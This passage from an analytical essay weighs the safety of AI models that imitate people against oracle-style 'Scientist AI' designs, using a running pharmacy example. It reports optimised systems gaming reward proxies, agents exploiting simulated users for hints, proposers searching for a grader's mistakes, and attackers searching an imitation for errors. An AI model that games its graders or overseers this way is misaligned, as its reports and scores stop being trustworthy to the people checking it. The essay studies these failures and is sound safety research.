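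Their proof also suggests a partial remedy. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, so an answer gets only an average score if the data is uninformative about it. More search against such a proxy eventually stops helping, but it never makes the results worse on average. In practice, the damage comes from networks that give answers high scores the data doesn't support. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes making selection more pessimistic to reduce this damage. It also notes that choosing the best of N answers keeps the result close to the original model unless N grows exponentially, so picking from a handful of drafts is much less risky.

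### Images and sentences that separate models from people

Reward models show what happens when a search optimises for high scores. Perception experiments show how much a model and a person can differ on inputs that are unusual for both.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded how a network responded to a natural picture at one stage of its processing. They then adjusted an image of random noise step by step until the network's response at that stage was almost the same. The result is a "model metamer", an image that looks different from the original but produces nearly the same response at that stage and therefore at every later one, including the final decision about what the picture shows.

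Two experiments, each with about 20 people, covered ten image-recognition networks. Participants sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. They could often recognise metamers made from the networks' early stages, but they did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise to them. The networks classified the same metamers as reliably as the original pictures. Two networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern.

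Changing how the networks were built or trained made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but in every network tested, metamers from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Networks that resisted ordinary adversarial examples did not reliably produce recognisable metamers. Training a network to remove one kind of mismatch with human perception may therefore leave the other in place.

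This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a model can agree with people on natural inputs and disagree with them completely on inputs a search can find. It doesn't show that the mismatches are dangerous. The networks learned to label pictures, not to copy a particular person, and mistaking noise for a dog is harmless. The search also looked for images that produced the same network responses as a given picture, so it shows how many different images the network responds to alike. It doesn't measure how often the network would do something harmful.

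More encouragingly, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks could recognise and to fail on the rest. Much of each network's mismatch with people is therefore specific to that network, and checking against a second network of a different kind might catch it. This check protects against a search aimed at one network, but not against a search aimed at mistakes that several networks share.

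Researchers can also use search to find out which model is wrong. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes adjusting an image until two models disagree about what it shows, then asking people what they see. A person can't agree with both models, so every answer counts against at least one of them, and the researchers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applies the method to language by searching for pairs of sentences where two models disagree about which is more likely, then asking people to choose. These pairs revealed differences between models that had seemed equally good at matching human judgements.

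Christiano's plan for checking predictors where they disagree works similarly. Both methods use human time much more efficiently than random testing, because all the models agree on most random questions. However, neither method can reveal an error that every model shares.

### Practising on simulated users

The best evidence about imitations of people in conversation comes from developers who train AI agents on simulated users. Reinforcement learning exploits anything unrealistic about these users. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of an AI tutor that practises on a simulated student who immediately understands every explanation, so the tutor doesn't need to learn to explain anything well.

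Simulated users differ from people even before anyone trains against them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers dealing with an AI agent in 165 airline and shop tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best model scored 76.0. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

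*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents with simulated customers played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. One agent practised on customers whose wording hardly varied, and another on customers whose wording varied more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training, and its score on shop tasks stayed high throughout with the original customers. But when GPT-4.1 played the customers, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

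The agent in this experiment was rewarded for making the right changes to a database, so it couldn't succeed just by pleasing the customer. It could still learn phrases that got extra hints out of the particular model imitating the customer. An objective test of success therefore doesn't stop a system from exploiting an imitation that helps it succeed.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, then tested the copies on real people. Some of the simulated users were ordinary language models told to play a user. Another, made from the same model, had learned to imitate what real people wrote in a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations out of 100.

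| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with a role-playing model | Trained with an imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitation of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second imitation, trained on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant that practised with the role-playing model gained 20 points with that model and about 12 with the others. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with an imitation of real users to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

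The result is encouraging for people who want to use imitations, because a model that had learned from real behaviour was a much better training partner than one that only played a role. Making the imitation larger brought a significant gain, but making the role-playing model larger did not. Training against the role-playing model was mostly wasted effort, though real people didn't judge the assistant to be worse than before. But Suh and colleagues note that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes, and a stronger or longer search might have found the imitation's flaws too.

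Other results are mixed or preliminary. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a smaller simulated user and another with a larger one. After four passes through the training tasks, each did better with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison depended on when training stopped. *MIMESIS* (2026) used a simulated user trained partly on human conversations. Agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, a much more general model. In *UserRL* (2025), trained agents tended to do better with real people than with simulated users, perhaps because people treated them as collaborators, but only five people took part, all doctoral students in computer science.

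Most of these studies replace one simulated user with another and treat the second as a substitute for people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) calls performance with real people the ultimate test and describes a way to run it by giving participants facts and instructions on cards as the conversation unfolds.

### Whether the errors add up to a plan

Christiano doubts that errors like these combine into anything dangerous. Discussing the people whose answers would train an amplification tree, he wrote that most of their possible errors did not seem likely to contribute to large-scale goal-directed behaviour. Errors can be systematic, and so worse than random noise, without turning the whole tree towards a harmful goal. He also expected developers to collect human answers on the kinds of questions that matter, and to notice if a model kept producing inputs containing threats or bribes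 aimed at the people answering. He was more concerned that heavily optimised outputs might corrupt those people.

His doubt is reasonable for errors that nobody selects. Suppose a fraud needs five wrongful approvals from the imitation of the pharmacist, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Since nothing makes these mistakes occur together, the fraud would happen by accident once in 10^30 attempts.

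A search can combine the imitation's mistakes to produce a particular result. If the wholesaler's software can look for each mistaken approval separately, it needs about a million tries for each, or five million for all five. The search supplies the goal and uses the mistakes as steps towards it, so the imitation doesn't need a goal of its own. Whether the result is dangerous depends much more on the search's goal and capability than on whether the imitation's errors had any pattern to begin with.

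In the experiments described here, optimised systems have so far learned to write long answers, fall silent or seek hints. No experiment found a system planning against people. This gives some support to Christiano's view, but the searches were weak compared with the systems he and Yudkowsky were discussing, and Gao and colleagues said that theirs could not have found a strategy of deliberate manipulation.

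### Advice against searching for a grader's mistakes

Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should avoid designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and aims only to get high marks from another part, the grader. The grader might be an imitation of a careful person. A plan that fools the grader scores as well as a good plan, so the more plans the system considers, the more it selects for the grader's mistakes.

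Two programs might plan restocking for the pharmacy. The first is designed to keep the shelves full, and its finished plan goes to the imitation of the pharmacist for approval. The second is designed to produce whatever plan the imitation will rate highest, so only its search favours wordings that the imitation wrongly rates highly. The first program's plan may also trigger an error in the imitation, but only by accident, about as often as an ordinary question would.

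The researchers argue that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs its plans to exploit that. This is their answer to the suggestion that developers could make the grader cleverer as the proposer improves, which relies on judging usually being easier. They also think the problem would arise with a goal as simple as making diamonds, so they don't attribute it to the difficulty of describing human values.

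Their advice is sound as far as it goes, but hard to put into practice. It concerns how a finished system makes decisions, and allows developers to use a grader in training. But training with a grader is itself a search for high marks, as the experiments with reward models show, and it might produce either of the two restocking programs. The first program also starts to turn into the second if it revises its plan every time the imitation rejects it.

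A milder option is to limit the search. Quantilizers do this by design, while a limit on total KL divergence may leave room for simple but harmful behaviour. Users can also fix a question's wording before they see any answers and keep count of the versions they try. If they choose among many answers, they can ask the real person, or a model that played no part in the selection, to judge the winner. If the answer won because of a flaw in the imitation, a judge without that flaw is less likely to rate it highly.

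### Measuring the cost of the next failure

A good test of the dispute would measure how the effort needed to find a failure changes as developers repair the ones already found. Researchers would build an imitation of several people who remained available for comparison, and write down in advance which answers would count as harmful departures. They would then run increasingly strong searches for one kind of answer, such as approval of an unsafe substitute. Some searches would try random wordings and others would use feedback.

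The people being imitated would answer the winning questions from the search, mixed with ordinary ones so that they couldn't tell which were which. This step matters because a person might give the same bad answer as the imitation. The developers would then add the people's answers to the training data and retrain the imitation before a new search.

If each round of retraining made the next failure ten times as expensive to find, a search that cost £1 at the start would cost £1 million after six rounds. Christiano's approach would then look practical against most opponents. If the cost stayed about the same after many rounds, or fell again whenever someone invented a better search, Yudkowsky's prediction about squiggles would have held up. The same test should be run on larger imitations, because Yudkowsky didn't expect extra computing power to help.

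Testing Christiano's doubt about goal-directed behaviour requires a separate measurement. Researchers could search for questions that produce something innocent, such as answers that users find helpful, and examine how the imitation's answers depart from a person's. If the departures were scattered oddities, the errors would be adding up only to what the search rewarded. If they repeatedly gave the imitation more access or influence, although the search did not reward that, his doubt would be much harder to maintain.

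## How oracles and real people fare on the same questions

Critics of models that imitate people usually prefer an oracle or the person being imitated. For the criticism to hold, that alternative has to do better on the same strange or heavily optimised question. A perfect oracle would never answer falsely, but nobody can build one, and a system trained to be an oracle has to extrapolate just as an imitation does. Real people also make mistakes on questions far from their ordinary experience, and a perfect imitation would copy those mistakes.

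### Harm from true answers

A perfect oracle answers strange questions as accurately as ordinary ones, so searching for a better wording doesn't help an attacker. If the wholesaler's software submits a thousand wordings of the question of whether its doubtful substitute is safe, the oracle answers truthfully every time.

True answers can still do harm. Suppose a man rings the pharmacy to ask whether his wife has been collecting contraceptive pills. An oracle would tell him, while the pharmacist, or a good imitation of her, would refuse. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people could use even an honest, goalless AI to design bioweapons or tailor propaganda. They propose that the system estimate the harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high.

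People can also search for questions whose answers favour them. The wholesaler could ask the oracle a thousand questions about the substitute and print only the dozen most flattering answers in a leaflet. Every sentence in the leaflet would be true, but a doctor who read it might still form a false belief.

Some questions have no single true answer, because the answer changes the facts. Suppose the pharmacy displays an oracle's forecast of whether paracetamol will run out this week. If the forecast is yes, customers stock up and the shelves empty. If it is no, they don't. Either forecast would come true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a published probability q to satisfy

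q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)),

where Q is the system's own estimate of y given x, and "do" means that the estimate takes account of the effects of publishing q. Several values may satisfy this, or none. If the owner orders extra stock only when the forecast is above 50%, the chance of a shortage might be 10% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one, so every possible forecast is wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of what to publish to a separate program with rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places the problem in that outer program, not in the predictor.

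### Training a system to estimate what is true

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities instead of imitating people or pursuing goals. One part would propose theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. They distrust imitation because people lie, make mistakes and have goals of their own. Telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people who have promised to tell the truth sometimes still lie.

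Michael Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the argument that imitations are probably existentially safe. The two positions are compatible, since an imitation might be very unlikely to cause extinction and still be a poor source of truth.

The 2026 paper describes how the training data would separate what is true from what people say. Suppose the pharmacist once said a syrup is safe for infants. An imitation learns to say the same. A Scientist AI's data would record that she said it, and when, and would treat the syrup's safety as a separate unknown. The system would then estimate the probability that the syrup is safe from everything its safety would help to explain, including clinical trials and what other pharmacists say. If she has repeated a mistake a thousand times, the imitation should repeat it, but the Scientist AI might attribute it to an out-of-date textbook. The paper sets requirements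 for this labelling but does not yet supply a finished method.

A system trained on correct answers might still learn to imitate whoever marked them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer marks its answers without error. The AI could learn to recognise correct code, or it could learn to predict the engineer's verdict. Both methods score perfectly in training. They differ only when the AI later judges code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see, which the second method approves.

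Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, the best-scoring system is certain to reproduce those mistakes. They say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. An AI intended as an oracle may therefore imitate the engineer when it answers strange questions.

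The first theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Real training is biased towards certain solutions, such as simpler ones, and these biases might favour honesty. Bengio and colleagues hope that requiring the system to state its reasons as separate claims, with probabilities that must be consistent with each other, will make it harder to keep a hidden belief. They admit this solves only part of the problem, because the system might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

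Developers have more ways to check an oracle than a model that imitates a person. If the syrup is unsafe, evidence should appear in hospital records, animal studies and the chemistry of its ingredients. There is hardly any evidence of what the pharmacist would say about a large prime number until somebody asks her. But somebody can ask her, whereas no one can directly look up a fact that is beyond human ability to check.

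### How far explicit uncertainty helps

A Scientist AI would average over plausible theories instead of relying on one. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug interaction equally well, but one gives a 90% chance of serious harm and the other 1%. The average is about 45%, so a system that rejects anything above 5% would block the prescription. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, and if it settled on the one that gives 1%, the system would allow the prescription.

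Averaging over theories also makes a model harder to exploit. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that an optimiser working with an overconfident model can find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. Averaging makes these less attractive, because a plan that looks wonderful under one theory usually looks ordinary under the others.

But the system can average only over theories it has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which gives the height of where you are standing. You may find peaks by luck or by guessing well from the terrain, but you can't be sure you have found them all. If the system never finds the theory that predicts harm, it may confidently report a 1% risk. Giving it every theory that scientists have already proposed would at least prevent it from overlooking those.

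The formal guarantee in the 2026 paper also has a gap for optimised questions. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure when the system is much surer than the evidence allows, for example when it gives a probability above 95% but perfect reasoning from the same data would give less than 90%. They show that more computation makes such failures rare among the questions users ask, provided that the system's estimates converge as they assume. A few overconfident answers may remain. As with the imitation's one-in-a-million errors, their rarity among ordinary questions doesn't protect against someone who searches for them.

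Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose own errors combine into a harmful plan. They imagine a Scientist AI that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to pass 100 dangerous messages to each. If it wrongly passed each one with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of passing all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000, a figure they offer only as an illustration. But an outside attacker could search for each error separately, as with the five wrongful approvals in the pharmacy fraud, and would need about a million tries here. The proof does not cover such attacks. The researchers expect the design to resist some of them, because it treats an instruction hidden in a document as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a command.

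An easier way to test an oracle is to check whether its probabilities are consistent. Suppose a supplier claims that a drug is out of stock. A model gives a 70% chance that the supplier is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the supplier is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if not. Together these imply a 78% chance that the claim is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the model answers 90% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

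In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven recent language models, none trained as a Scientist AI. Direct answers from the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their implied answers by less than two percentage points on average. Three others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the question. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. Direct answers that differed widely from the implied answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those that differed little.

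The check is useful because researchers can run it without knowing the truth. But a model can be consistently wrong, and an attacker could search for questions where it is. Potash's questions were well-defined problems that came with all the necessary evidence, so they don't show how these models perform on strange ones.

### People outside their ordinary range

Real people may have similar weaknesses. Machine-learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and unfamiliar data, and Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect people's values to be free of the same trouble. Even a well-meaning AI could expose these weaknesses by giving people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or by offering moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that tried to find out what people most like could, in effect, be searching for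 inputs on which their values fail.

*Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI that counts as safe only because it has passed some tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". This describes the pharmacist at work rather well. She has proved trustworthy behind a counter, with colleagues nearby and laws to follow, but neither she nor anyone else knows how she would act with unlimited power. The comparison is harsh, though, because her honesty also comes from her upbringing, friendships and failures, which cover far more kinds of situation than the record used to train the model that imitates her.

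Christiano has used a similar picture, in which there is a right way to answer questions and learning has shaped a person to approximate it. The person does well on familiar questions, but we should expect them to fail on unfamiliar ones. Developers would like a network to learn the right way to answer without inheriting the person's failures, though it may have failures of its own.

Christiano saw that a preference for simple solutions could push a would-be oracle towards imitating people, a difficulty that bears on Friedl and colleagues' theorem. A network that predicts human behaviour must already contain a good model of how people answer questions. It can reuse that model with almost no extra capacity, whereas learning to answer correctly takes more. Christiano looked for ways to reduce the capacity the honest solution needs, since people's answers approximate the right ones, but he found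 the case tricky.

Human weaknesses matter most for amplification, where one faithful copy of a person can pass a bad idea to another. One commenter on such systems expected the most dangerous ideas to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, and thought adversarial images were the wrong comparison. A small change could break a pattern of flashing lights that made each reader pass it on, but an idea that people naturally restate and strengthen would survive such a change. A tree of perfect copies could resist such ideas only if the person being copied could.

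### Steering people through a model of them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that searching a model of people for weaknesses can find ones that real people share. They trained a neural network to predict human choices in simple tasks, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, and then tested the adversary on real participants.

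In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two options that might pay a reward. The adversary tried to steer them towards one option but had to assign the same number of rewards to each. Participants chose its target about 70% of the time. The adversary tended to assign the other option's rewards when it expected participants to choose its target, so few participants saw those rewards. In a second task, participants had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary chose the order of the symbols, which raised the number of mistakes by about a quarter. In a third, it played a trustee who received participants' investments, and it could learn either to keep more of the money or to share it more evenly.

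These were small laboratory tasks, and participants couldn't ask anyone what was going on. But the result means that an attacker can practise on an imitation of someone before approaching the real person. If the pharmacist deals with 200 requests a day, trying a million wordings on her would take 5,000 days, and she would grow suspicious long before the end. The wholesaler's software could try them all on her imitation in an afternoon and send her only the one that worked best.

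Experiments with images also show that people and networks share some weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures slightly, in ways that misled several image classifiers at once. When people saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second, the changes swayed their answers too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people as long as they liked to say which of two altered versions of one picture looked more like, for instance, a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

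The effect on people was much weaker than on the networks. People leaned slightly towards "cat" in a forced choice, which is a much smaller error than calling a vase a cat, and they saw only noise in many of the metamers that networks classified with confidence. Most of the errors that a search finds in an image classifier seem to be specific to the network, with only a small share also affecting people.

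Persuasion may be different, because people already exploit human weaknesses when they argue. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This supports Christiano's concern that heavily optimised outputs might corrupt the people who provide the training data, although it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, since a donor may have heard a good argument for giving.

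### A bad copy or a bad answer

When a model that imitates a person gives a harmful answer, either it has imitated the person inaccurately or the person would have given the same answer. These two failures look the same in the output but need different remedies.

Suppose the wholesaler's software tries 100,000 wordings. One in 1,000 gets a wrong "yes" from the imitation but would not get one from the pharmacist, and one in 10,000 would get a wrong "yes" from both. The search finds about 100 wordings of the first kind and 10 of the second. If the pharmacist reviews all 110, she rejects the 100 and approves the 10. Training the imitation on more of her answers would likewise correct only the 100. To catch the other 10, developers need another source of answers, such as a second pharmacist, a reference book or an oracle.

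This limits how well the real person can serve as a safeguard. An imitator that refers doubtful questions to her can be almost as safe as she is, but no safer. Her mistakes also complicate tests of imitations. Researchers who compare the imitation only with the truth will attribute her mistakes to the copying, but if they compare it only with her, they will miss the mistakes she and the imitation share.

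People also sometimes give false answers on purpose. One commenter on amplification imagined a person who is asked for the capital of France and knows that answering "42" will save the world, while any other answer will doom it. An oracle would answer "Paris", but a good person would answer "42", and so would a faithful copy. In ordinary life, the pharmacist might tell the suspicious husband that she can't find any record. Anyone who relies on an imitation of a good person for facts has to allow for deliberate false answers like these.

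### What the pharmacist can do that her imitation may not

Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release. The pharmacist keeps learning, remembers yesterday's customers and can leave the counter. She has several ways to handle a question she doesn't trust, though evidence is mixed on whether people use them well.

The pharmacist can notice that a question is odd. This is easy when the oddity is obvious, but harder when the question sounds normal. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. An optimised question might fool the pharmacist similarly, particularly if the software that chose it had first been used to test questions on a good model of her.

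A real person can refuse to go on, but that doesn't guarantee that they will. In 1966, Hofling and colleagues described an experiment in which an unknown doctor telephoned hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would refuse. An imitation trained on what nurses say they would do would therefore be much more cautious than the nurses in the experiment.

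Consulting others seems to help a lot. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. They changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from talking to colleagues. A model imitating the pharmacist might write that it will check with a colleague, because the pharmacist often says so. Unless developers connect the model to a real colleague, it can only predict the reply, and that prediction may contain the same error.

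She can ask what the customer means, as people often do. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversation in 12 languages and found that somebody asked for clarification or repetition about once every 1.4 minutes. This is good evidence that people check their understanding, though most of these checks dealt with ordinary mishearing rather than deception. A model that imitates people could learn this habit from transcripts, but not from records that pair each question only with a final answer.

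Finally, the pharmacist can take her time. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), people judged news headlines quickly while doing another task, then reconsidered them without time pressure. After thinking, they believed fewer of the false headlines and no fewer of the true ones. A language model can also spend longer on a question by writing out its reasoning. But a pharmacist who tells a customer to come back tomorrow may sleep on it, look something up or hear that another shop has had the same request. A model imitating her can give the same reply without any of that happening.

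More thought doesn't always make people safer. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms, but one commenter saw it as a danger. A person might reason their way to a theory that requires killing a whole class of people, and be held back only by a gut feeling that this is wrong. An imitation that copied the pharmacist's reasoning better than her gut feelings would lose that check. The record is also more likely to contain her reasoning than her gut feelings, because she is more likely to have put it into words.
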